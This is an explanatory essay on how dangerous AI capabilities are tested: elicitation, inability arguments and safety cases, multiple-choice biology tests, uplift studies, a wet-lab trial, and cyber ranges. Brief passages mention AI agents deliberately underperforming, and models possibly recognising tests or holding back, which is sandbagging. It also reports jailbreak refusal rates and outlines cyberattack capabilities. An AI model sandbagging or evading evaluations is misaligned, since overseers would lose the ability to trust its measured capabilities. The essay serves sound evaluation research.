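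Repeating the test helps if the results are independent. Two failures in a row would then lower the chance that the agent has the ability from 20% to about 0.5%. But if the agent failed the first time because it lacked a tool it would have in reality, it will probably fail again for the same reason, so the second failure adds almost no evidence.

### Getting the best out of an agent

The 3% figure depends on able agents passing 90% of the time, which they will only do if the tester gives them a proper chance. *Elicitation* is the effort a tester makes, through prompts, tools, training or time, to bring out an agent's best performance. For example, an AI system that needs to run code to solve a problem will fail if the tester only lets it write text.

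Suppose poor elicitation cuts the able agents' pass rate from 90% to 50%, while unable agents still pass 30% of the time. A failure now leaves a 15% chance that the agent is able, the same as a failure on the very hard test above. The tasks are still easy, but poor elicitation has made failure much less informative. A pass is also weaker evidence, since it raises the chance that the agent is able to only 29%.

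If elicitation is so bad that able agents pass no more often than unable ones, the result provides no evidence of ability, and the assessor should stay at 20%. If an agent deliberately underperforms, failure could even be a sign of ability, and that problem needs separate treatment.

Elicitation can greatly change a model's score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, on a test of buffer overflows, which are flaws that let an attacker write more data into a program's memory than the program has set aside for it. In the original test, CyberSecEval 2, the model exploited only 5% of the flaws. A later project called Naptime gave the same model better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a problem in steps. The model then exploited 71%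 of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

Anyone who had relied on the 5% would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model, which hadn't changed. The result also shows that better elicitation can overturn even a score far below passing.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) say in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that how hard a tester should try depends on who might misuse the system. Limited effort may be enough if the worry is an unskilled attacker. For sophisticated attackers, the tester should use the best known methods, which usually include scaffolding, tools such as a web browser, and *fine-tuning* (further training on examples of the task). The tester keeps improving the prompts and software on a practice set of problems until the system stops failing for trivial reasons and further work brings little gain.

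### An agent that never succeeds

If an agent fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be well above zero. Let p be its chance of success on each run. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the upper limit to be the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
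|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For more than about 30 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

Whether 3% is low enough depends on how many people will try. If the true success rate is 3%, the upper limit after 100 failed runs, another 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. That may not matter if each attempt takes a skilled team months, but it matters a great deal if thousands of people can each try in an afternoon.

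The limit applies only to the task and conditions tested. A thousand failures with the wrong tools show that the agent rarely succeeds with those tools, but it may still succeed with the right ones. Similarly, 100 failed runs on a single problem are weak evidence about other problems, because the agent may lack one fact that only this problem requires.

### Judging a whole task from its steps

Testers often can't run a dangerous task from beginning to end, but they can test some of its steps. If a step is necessary, the agent can't complete the whole task more often than it completes that step:

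$$P(\text{whole task}) \le \min_i P(\text{step}_i)$$

An agent that manages three steps of a task 99% of the time and the fourth 2% of the time will complete the task at most 2% of the time. The tester doesn't need to know whether the steps are independent, or even to test the other three. This makes failure on a single step very useful evidence, provided the agent has no way round that step.

An AI system that fails at one step can often reach the same goal another way. A system that can't guess a password, for example, may find one in an old email. A person working with the system may also be able to do the step it can't, or pay someone else to do it. In that case, the success rate that matters is the rate for the person and the system together.

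Success on the individual steps is much weaker evidence about the whole attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent completes each one 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack 19% of the time (0.95³²). If it can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, it fails a step only 0.25% of the time (0.05²) and completes the whole attack 92% of the time (0.9975³²).

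One extra attempt per step therefore turns an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Retries may help less in practice. An agent that doesn't understand a step will probably fail it again, and it can't retry if it hasn't noticed the failure or if the first attempt has alerted the defenders.

The 95% figures are even less informative if the steps aren't independent. If all the steps fail on the same runs, the agent completes the attack 95% of the time. If the steps fail on different runs, it may never complete the attack, because 32 steps that each fail 5% of the time produce enough failures for every run to include at least one. A tester who has measured only the separate steps can't tell which case applies.

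Long tests can also make an agent look less able than it is. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if every answer is right. An agent that gets each sum right 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of these exercises, even though the arithmetic is no harder.

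### Ability and difficulty on one scale

An assessor can ask how difficult the tasks were and where the agent began to fail, instead of asking whether it passed. If ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, the assessor can predict how the agent would do on a task that nobody has tried.

Zhou and colleagues built such a system for language models. They wrote 18 scales for the demands of a question, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding of other minds. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". They had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing collections of tests, using written descriptions of each level. Its ratings agreed closely with the consensus ratings of five people.

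The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the question demands 4. Its surplus of 3 on the third scale doesn't make up for the shortfall. The reasoning is the same as with necessary steps, except that the weak point is an ability.

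To predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program on the ratings and results. They used AUROC to measure how well the program told successes from failures. If we pick at random one question the model got right and one it got wrong, AUROC is the probability that the program gave the first a higher chance of success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

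| Questions to predict | Average for all 15 models | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks like those in training | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| From entirely new collections of tests | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

These are good results, and on new material the method beat two others that predicted success from the text of the question. But its predictions became less accurate as the questions became less familiar, and accuracy fell most for o1, the model with the highest overall score. That is a concern because assessors most need good predictions for the most capable models on unfamiliar tasks. Strong models aren't always hard to predict, though. On the new collections, the method did better with GPT-4o than with any other model.

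Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the paper's *Nature* version, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks. That figure may be too high. In the paper's 2025 version, GPT-4o's 0.88 is an AUROC on familiar tasks, not the share of predictions that were correct. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so always predicting success would be 71% accurate.

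#### The danger of extrapolation

Dangerous tasks are likely to be harder than the questions in existing tests. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they had very few good questions at level 5 or above, and that the best models still got a fair share of those right. To complete the curves, they assumed that every model's success rate drops to zero by level 20, and gave this assumption half the total weight in the fit. Above level 5, the curve therefore depends more on this assumption than on the models' actual answers.

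The psychometric formula that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues apply to AI systems shows that this can go badly wrong. Suppose agent A has an ability (θ) of 5 and a steepness (a) of 1, while agent B has an ability of 6 and a steepness of 0.7.

| Difficulty | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% |
| 8 | 5% | 20% |

With tasks only at levels 1 to 3, a tester would need well over a thousand runs of each agent at each level to tell the agents apart reliably. But at level 8, agent B is four times as likely to succeed. The error could be even larger if the formula is wrong at high levels, for example because an agent learns a trick that makes many hard tasks easy.

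The scales may also leave out abilities that a dangerous task requires. Zhou and colleagues' questions seldom required a model to act, see what happened and change its plan, as a computer attack would.

### The inability argument

A company that releases an AI system because the system failed tests of dangerous abilities is making an *inability argument*. Goemans and colleagues define this as arguing that a system can't do a dangerous thing even without safeguards. Companies had usually left the argument unstated, so the researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British government's AI Safety Institute, wrote out a version for cyberattacks. They also describe two other arguments that a company can make for a system's safety, that safeguards prevent the harm or that the system could do the harm but can be trusted not to.

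They make a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear plants and railways already use safety cases. The case is a tree with a broad claim at the top, supported by narrower and narrower claims down to ones specific enough to test. The researchers also list *defeaters*, or ways the argument could fail.

#### The risk and the easiest scenarios

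The top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't define "unacceptable" with a number because they think test results can't yet support one.

The claim then splits into one about conventional attacks, which a company can list and test for, and one about novel attacks, which it can't foresee. To handle novel attacks, the company has to watch for trouble after release and be ready to withdraw the system. This could fail if the damage happens too fast, or if the company is reluctant to withdraw a profitable product. And if it has published the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, other people have copies the company can't recall.

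For conventional attacks, the company describes scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, an AI system helps a technical person with no security training match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The company tests the easiest scenarios that would still do serious harm. If the system can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones.

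One reason this argument may not hold is that governments keep some attack methods secret, so the company may not know which scenarios are easiest. Another is that what is easy for people may not be easy for machines. Zhou and colleagues point out that language models may solve very hard university mathematics problems and still struggle with some basic arithmetic. A system could therefore fail an "easy" scenario and succeed at a "hard" one.

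#### The proxy tasks

The company next chooses harmless tasks to represent each scenario. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set of exercises tests whether the agent can find flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them. Scoring is simple because it only requires checking whether the agent retrieved the string.

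The company also has to decide what score would be worrying. Ideally, it does this by giving the same exercises to non-experts and apprentices who have only internet search. If non-experts using the AI system still score below the apprentices, the claim stands. However, volunteers may not try as hard as real criminals, and they work under different constraints.

Failing a test may not prove that a system lacks a dangerous ability. A company that wants to release a system has a reason to choose tasks that the system does badly. Tests of separate skills also may not show what the system can do when it combines them.

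#### The evaluation settings

Testers can let the system work alone, give it hints, or measure how much it helps people who use it as an assistant. A company may need more than one of these methods, because a skilled attacker could build software that lets the system act by itself, and this might achieve more than a person typing questions into a chat window.

Finally, the company has to show that its tests drew out the system's best performance. It can have outsiders review its methods and the records of individual runs, and it can watch public leaderboards for better techniques. But attackers may keep their own improvements secret, and a state may have a private collection of software flaws to use for fine-tuning. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the score that counts as worrying low enough to leave room for some such improvement.

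Some claims in the tree have no supporting evidence. For example, Goemans and colleagues assume that they have identified all the main causes of poor elicitation. They also treat every claim as either true or false, but suggest giving each one a probability in future versions.

Doing so would probably make the argument much weaker. The weakest-step rule applies here too, since an argument that needs all its claims can't be more certain than the least certain of them. If it needed 20 independent claims and each was 95% likely to be true, the chance that they were all true would be only 36%. If a claim turned out to be false, the system might still be safe, but the company would no longer have proof that it was.

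### Can a test ever prove inability?

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that tests can't show that a system lacks a dangerous ability, because they establish only a lower bound on what it can do. A system that breaks into a practice server can do at least that much, but one that fails might succeed with better tools or more training. Testers have no principled way to know when they have seen the best a system can do.

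However, the lower bound applies only to the proxy task. In the worked example, an agent that passes has certainly done the proxy task, but there is only a 43% chance that it can do the target task. Barnett and Thiergart accept that success in one setting may not carry over to another.

A system that learns as it works might narrowly fail every part of a dangerous task in testing, then pick up the missing skills from documents or its own mistakes during a real attempt.

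In terms of Bayes' rule, their objection is that nobody knows how often an able agent would pass. After a failure, the chance that the agent is able could be 3% if able agents pass 90% of the time, or 20% if they pass 30% of the time. The objection is strong when a system has only just failed, or when testers have tried only one method. It is less convincing when a system fails by a wide margin after many skilled people have tried to make it succeed. But it is hard to know how wide the margin should be, since better software and extra attempts alone raised performance on buffer overflows from 5% to 100%.

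Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse by people. In that case, a tester only needs to find what an attacker could get the system to do, not everything it could do. Testers may have an advantage over attackers, because they can use a version without safety training and fine-tune it for the dangerous task. They lose this advantage if the company publishes the weights or someone steals them. They are also more likely to outdo an amateur than a government with specialists and secret data. The exception doesn't cover a system that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out.

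*Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, the British AI Security Institute's summary of its work with Goemans, takes a middle position. It calls the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities. Confidence should fall as a system's results approach the worrying score, because small errors in the tasks, the threshold or the elicitation start to matter.

#### How long does a failure count?

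A failure is evidence about one system at one time. Companies also want to know whether the next system will be safe to build, so they look for *precursor* abilities, easier skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. If a model lacks the precursor, the company assumes it can keep developing the model until the next round of tests.

Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways that testing for a precursor can fail to warn of the dangerous ability. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor so quickly that both appear between one test and the next. A single improvement may also produce both at once, leaving no warning period. Better scaffolding could do this without any new training.

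### Tests that can only reassure

Critics of dangerous-capability testing object that when a system fails a test, people conclude that it is probably safe, but when it passes, they say that the test was too easy and ask for a harder one.

In biology, an AI system can pass harder and harder tests and still leave doubt about whether it is dangerous. If it answers textbook questions, it might only be repeating what anyone could look up. Questions that experts can't solve with a search engine still test knowledge rather than laboratory work, so testers also ask the system to find the fault in a failed experiment. Even if it can do that, a beginner might not know what to ask or have the practical skill to follow the advice. If the system successfully coached beginners in a real laboratory, sceptics could still say that the microbe was easier to make than a dangerous one, or that terrorists wouldn't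 have such good equipment.

Each of these replies is reasonable, and Bayes' rule supports them, since passing an easy test leaves plenty of doubt. But AI systems can improve faster than testers can build harder tests. A company's system might pass every available test without producing a result that would persuade anyone to accept an expensive delay.

One remedy is to agree beforehand on a test so demanding that a pass would justify action. Researchers could, for instance, ask non-experts to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish in a basic laboratory, with half using an AI system and half using only the internet. If the AI group succeeded, that would be much stronger evidence than a quiz score. But the trial would be slow and expensive. And if both groups succeeded, the danger would exist with or without AI.

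Another remedy is for a company to take precautions as soon as it can no longer show that a system is unable to do harm, without waiting for proof that it can. In the worked example, the company would act on a 43% chance that the system can do harm.

### When systems stop failing

Inability arguments have become harder to make because systems have passed so many tests. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from around the start of 2025, describes LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024. By September, an OpenAI model had scored 75% on its test of correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% scored by human experts with internet access. In the same article, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

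For cyberattacks, OpenAI's inability argument lapsed in stages during 2026. The company's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a High level and a Critical level above it. In February, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" that a new model called Astra was Critical, though it hadn't yet concluded that Astra was. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the model's safeguards.

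On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. The flaws were in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

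In separate tests run by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user to take full control of a well-protected operating system.

These passes are much stronger evidence than most because finding a new flaw in real software is part of the target task. The test harms nobody if the testers keep the result private and tell the software's makers. But the results don't prove everything in OpenAI's definition, since a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems. OpenAI also made the judgement about its own model, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the decision from a company briefing.

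OpenAI released Astra two days later, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). By then, OpenAI's argument that Astra was safe depended on safeguards. In its tests of *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the previous model. Other software is supposed to catch requests the model doesn't refuse.

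The reasoning about failures also applies to safeguards, but here the people trying to break the safeguards are the ones being tested. If they fail, the company has evidence that the safeguards work, but that evidence is only as good as the testers' skill, tools and number of attempts.

A company can lose the inability argument for one danger and keep it for another. OpenAI's report on two later models, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rated both Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released at the High level for AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level. Scores on some biology tests had fallen slightly, and thezvi was concerned that the models might have recognised the tests or held back.

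Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also still bases part of its safety argument on what its models can't do. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the argument about models with harmful aims begins with the claim that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". One limitation the report lists is that those capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

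## What can written tests show?

Written questions are the easiest proxy tasks to run. A tester can put thousands of them to an AI system in an afternoon, without anyone handling a microbe or breaking into a computer. These questions belong at the bottom of Miller's pyramid because they test what someone knows rather than what they can do.

### Questions about dangerous knowledge

An early public set of such questions is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and technical consultants worked out ways that AI might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer network, then wrote multiple-choice questions about what that person would need to know (Li, Pan and colleagues, *The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). The set cost more than $200,000 to develop. One version has 4,157 questions, and the version in the conference proceedings has 3,668.

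A public exam on making weapons could help people make them, so the questions cover knowledge that comes before the dangerous knowledge, lies close to it or forms one part of it. For example, a question might cover how a cyberweapon infects a machine without explaining how to build the rest. The team removed questions that experts flagged as too sensitive. Two more specialists checked every biology and chemistry question, and the team took legal advice on US export controls.

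Each question has four possible answers, so blind guessing scores 25%. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is:

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

Zephyr-7B, a small language model that anyone can download, scored 65.5% on the biology questions. By this formula, it answered about 54% of them correctly without guessing. The true share may be lower, because a model that can rule out two wrong answers guesses right more often than one choosing at random.

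Li and colleagues consider a low score reassuring, but say that a model with a high score may still be harmless because it may be unable to put its knowledge together in the right order.

To check whether the harmless questions were a good proxy for the sensitive ones, the researchers gave Zephyr-7B and a larger model 122 of the biology questions they had removed and kept private. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions. The researchers then used *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge. Zephyr-7B's score on the public biology questions fell to 29.3%, close to guessing, and its score on the private questions also fell.

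This is good evidence that the public questions can substitute for the private ones, although it comes from only two models. But the private questions are also multiple-choice, so the check only compares one written test with another. It can't show whether either test predicts what someone could do in a laboratory.

Publishing a test also lets the answers spread. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported that a few participants came across questions from two public test sets posted in full online. An AI system could be trained on the same pages and memorize the answers.

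### Finding the fault in an experiment

In newer tests, the candidate has to work out what went wrong in an experiment, which takes more than remembering facts. A harmless equivalent would describe how someone baked a loaf that didn't rise, then list six statements about possible causes. The candidate would have to pick all the true statements and none of the false ones.

The Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test use this format, with four to ten statements per question. A guesser would get the whole answer right about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. A score of 40% is therefore much more impressive on these tests than on WMDP.

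Human experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except AI and their colleagues. According to Zhang and colleagues, they scored 22.2% on the virology test and 31.0% on the pathogen test. Reflection AI's more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 52% on virology and 61% on pathogens for Beam, a model whose weights the company has published. The company ran these tests itself, using versions without pictures. More capable models may score higher.

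When an experiment fails in a laboratory, virologists can look at the cells again, repeat a step or ask a colleague. They can't do most of this in the written test, so an expert score of 22% doesn't mean that they misdiagnose four out of five failed experiments in practice.

Reflection AI rated Beam's biological weapons risk as "Limited" despite the model's scores. This rating means the model doesn't make the threat materially worse than comparable open models do. A model can therefore outscore the experts by a wide margin and still get this rating if those models also outscore them.

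### Giving the questions to people

A model's own score leaves out the person who would use it. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with ordinary resources. To measure it, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people working without AI, people working with AI, and the AI system working alone. The people without AI should still have search engines and reference works, because otherwise the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of AI. The uplift ratio is:

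$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

A ratio of 1 means AI makes no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with AI as without it. Testing the AI system alone shows whether the people contribute anything or just pass on its answers.

Zhang and colleagues made all three comparisons on computer-based biology tasks. Ten people with no scientific background answered written questions over two months, switching between AI and the ordinary internet. Another 47 people, who had studied science or engineering and could program, worked on longer computing tasks, usually one each. Those with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025 together and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

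AI greatly improved the beginners' scores. On the virology test, they scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, which was higher than the experts' score. Overall, their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. The paper describes beginners with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

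The exception was a virus-design task on which beginners scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that explained the method, so nobody needed AI to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result less reliable, but it's a plausible example of how uplift depends on what the people without AI already have.

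Models often scored higher alone than beginners did with their help. In a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while beginners who could consult several models scored 25.3%. The beginners could have pasted each question into the best model and copied its answer, but they lost marks by choosing the wrong model, asking a different question or overruling a correct answer.

#### Marking a written plan

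Testers can also ask people to write a plan, which experts then mark. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested non-experts in this way. Their odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone. The share of people who succeeded rose by a smaller factor. An increase of this size in the odds would raise a success rate of 10% to 34%, or one of 50% to 82%.

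Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe a larger study run by Amazon. Participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. For the first three kinds, they had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the subject. One group planned with only the internet and then revised the plan with AI the next day, another had only the internet, and a third had AI from the start. This let the researchers measure AI's help with writing a plan separately from its help with improving one.

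The experts who marked the plans didn't know who had used AI. They judged some of the instructions in the AI-assisted plans to be as good as an expert's, so an assessor who looked only at the best plans would have concluded that AI was dangerous in every field. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks.

Earlier studies of planning also gave mixed results. In Vaccaro and colleagues' list, Anthropic measured an uplift of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and 1.5 in a later study of the same model. The research organisation RAND got 0.94 from 15 teams planning attacks, so the teams with AI did slightly worse than those without. OpenAI got 1.15 from 100 people on research tasks. Only the 2.1 was statistically significant.

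Nobody carries out these plans, so an expert's mark is a prediction about whether the plan would work. If the experts overlook a practical difficulty, they will give a bad plan a good mark.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 153 beginners doing hands-on work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked four hours a day for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the then-latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety filters.

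The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The last task was measuring RNA. Researchers use this type of virus to carry genes into cells, and it isn't known to cause disease.

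The researchers told the participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a method, then choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the people assessing the results didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. The table compares these results with those from the computer-based study.

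| Task | With AI | Internet alone | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 27.7% | 5.1% | 5.4 |
| Pathogen questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 41.3% | 10.4% | 4.0 |
| Virus design with the key paper supplied (Zhang and colleagues) | 53.4% | 58.2% | 0.9 |
| Keeping cells alive (Hong and colleagues) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

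The two studies tested different people on different tasks, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable. But both used models from mid-2025, and the large advantage on the troubleshooting questions almost disappeared in the laboratory.

AI did help people get started. When Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner on average. In a longer trial, more of this early progress might have led to completed tasks.

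#### What the trial leaves open

So few people finished that the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that, for a typical task of this kind, AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of beginners would manage a task with the internet alone, the best estimate with AI would be 28%, but anything from 15% to 52% would be plausible.

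The interval therefore allows for AI reducing the number of people who succeed, making no difference, or more than doubling it. Under the model, there is an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

Vaccaro and colleagues warn against treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. They want researchers to decide beforehand how much uplift would be worrying, then show that the plausible range falls below it. With their example threshold, an uplift of 5, the laboratory result is reassuring because the top of its interval is 2.62. It would not be reassuring if the threshold were a doubling, because the interval extends above 2.

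The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they observed, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling. Even the trial they ran needed a fully equipped laboratory for 39 days.

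The result is also more than a year old, and AI systems have improved since. Vaccaro and colleagues list Anthropic's figures for a virus-reconstruction task, which show an uplift of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the laboratory trial, and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out after the trial ended. These figures are ratios of task scores, so they don't show how many people could have made the virus. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a fair estimate of the worst that newer models could do.

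### Why the advantage shrinks

Laboratory work takes manual skill that is hard to put into words. Someone can read exactly how to keep bacteria out of a dish of cells and still contaminate it by touching the wrong surface. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show the hand movements.

Beginners also have to know what to ask. A written test gives the AI system a complete description of the problem in an expert's vocabulary. In the laboratory, a beginner has to notice that the cells look unhealthy and work out which details matter. A photograph might help, but 40% of the people with AI never uploaded one. Those who used AI more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so asking more questions doesn't seem to solve the problem.

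The same difficulty arises in medicine. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford found that language models did well on medical questions, but members of the public who used the models did not. The writer of an exam question includes the symptoms needed to answer it, but a patient may leave out a symptom that would have changed the answer.

Other errors become clear only when someone tries to use the answer. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA assembly task. An expert might have spotted these mistakes on the page, but a beginner had to do the experiment and see it fail. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct about as often.

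Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

These obstacles may not last. Beginners could get better at using AI, and an AI system with a camera could point out their mistakes as they happened. Trained biologists don't face most of these obstacles, so the small uplift among beginners is weak evidence about how much AI helps experts.

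### Checking safe tasks against dangerous ones

If uplift can be 4 or 5 on written tests and close to 1 in the laboratory, an assessor needs to know which written tests predict practical results. Vaccaro and colleagues would measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and check whether high uplift on the first task in a pair goes with high uplift on the second. The virology questions and the laboratory trial are roughly one such pair, but one pair can't establish a correlation.

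The main text and the appendix use inconsistent standards. The R² of 0.25 in the main text means a correlation of 0.5, but the appendix uses a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6% of the variation. With that correlation, a system with above-average uplift on the proxy would have only a 58% chance of above-average uplift on the other task.

The uplift ratio can also mislead, because luck alone can make it infinite. The ratio is infinite when nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that AI has made a new kind of harm possible. If the true success rate is 6.6% with or without AI, a study with 20 people in each group has about a one in five chance of producing an infinite ratio.

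#### From similar tasks to the real one

The most serious difficulty is that assessors can measure uplift only on pairs of safe tasks. They would have to assume that the same relationship holds when the second task is dangerous.

To support this assumption, Vaccaro and colleagues rely on their measure of task similarity, a score S based on 18 features such as the expertise and materials required. A formula converts it into the probability that the proxy is valid:

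$$P(\text{valid}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 S)}}$$

In their example, the proxy task is designing a way to make a harmless protein, and the target task is planning how to acquire dangerous biological materials. The two tasks have a similarity score of 0.78. With β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59, the proxy has an 88% chance of being valid.

These two values are made up to illustrate the method, and they give less impressive results for other scores. For example, a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid. Researchers would have to estimate the values from real pairs of tasks, and the estimates would be most uncertain for tasks unlike any they had tested.

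In the example, the two tasks' ratings for the thinking and knowledge required never differ by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ratings on the four features that describe risk, such as how far the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it, differ by 0.4 to 0.6. A good proxy should differ from the real task in this way, since it requires the same skill without the danger. But if every task in the validation data is safe, the data can't show whether danger itself changes how well people perform.

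It could easily do so. Someone making a real weapon may have to work in secret, buy materials without attracting attention and manage without a professional laboratory. They might also have years instead of eight weeks.

Researchers can build some of these conditions into safe tasks. For example, they could make volunteers find their own equipment, which Hong and colleagues did not do. If written scores still predicted success under these harder conditions, assessors would have more reason to rely on those scores. But no safe task can include a microbe that might kill the person handling it, so researchers would still have to guess how fear of infection affects a beginner's work.

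## How is a dangerous computer task staged in a virtual environment?

A copy of a database program runs the same way on an isolated computer as it does in a hospital, whereas a harmless microbe differs from the dangerous one it stands in for. Testers can therefore let an AI agent break into real software with real attack tools, on machines that hold nothing of value. The people around the software, such as staff who might notice the attack, are much harder to copy.

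A *cyber range* is a network of computers built for practising or testing attacks. The computers are usually virtual machines, programs that each imitate a whole computer, so one server can hold a small company's network. Simpler tasks may need only one virtual machine and a few imitation services.

### Building the test

The tester first chooses a specific harm that clearly either happens or doesn't, such as an intruder copying a customer database. A worry such as "AI could help criminals attack companies" is too vague to test. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began building its own ranges around particular risks. The public capture-the-flag exercises it had been adapting were too simple and unrealistic, and they poorly represented how defenders monitor a network.

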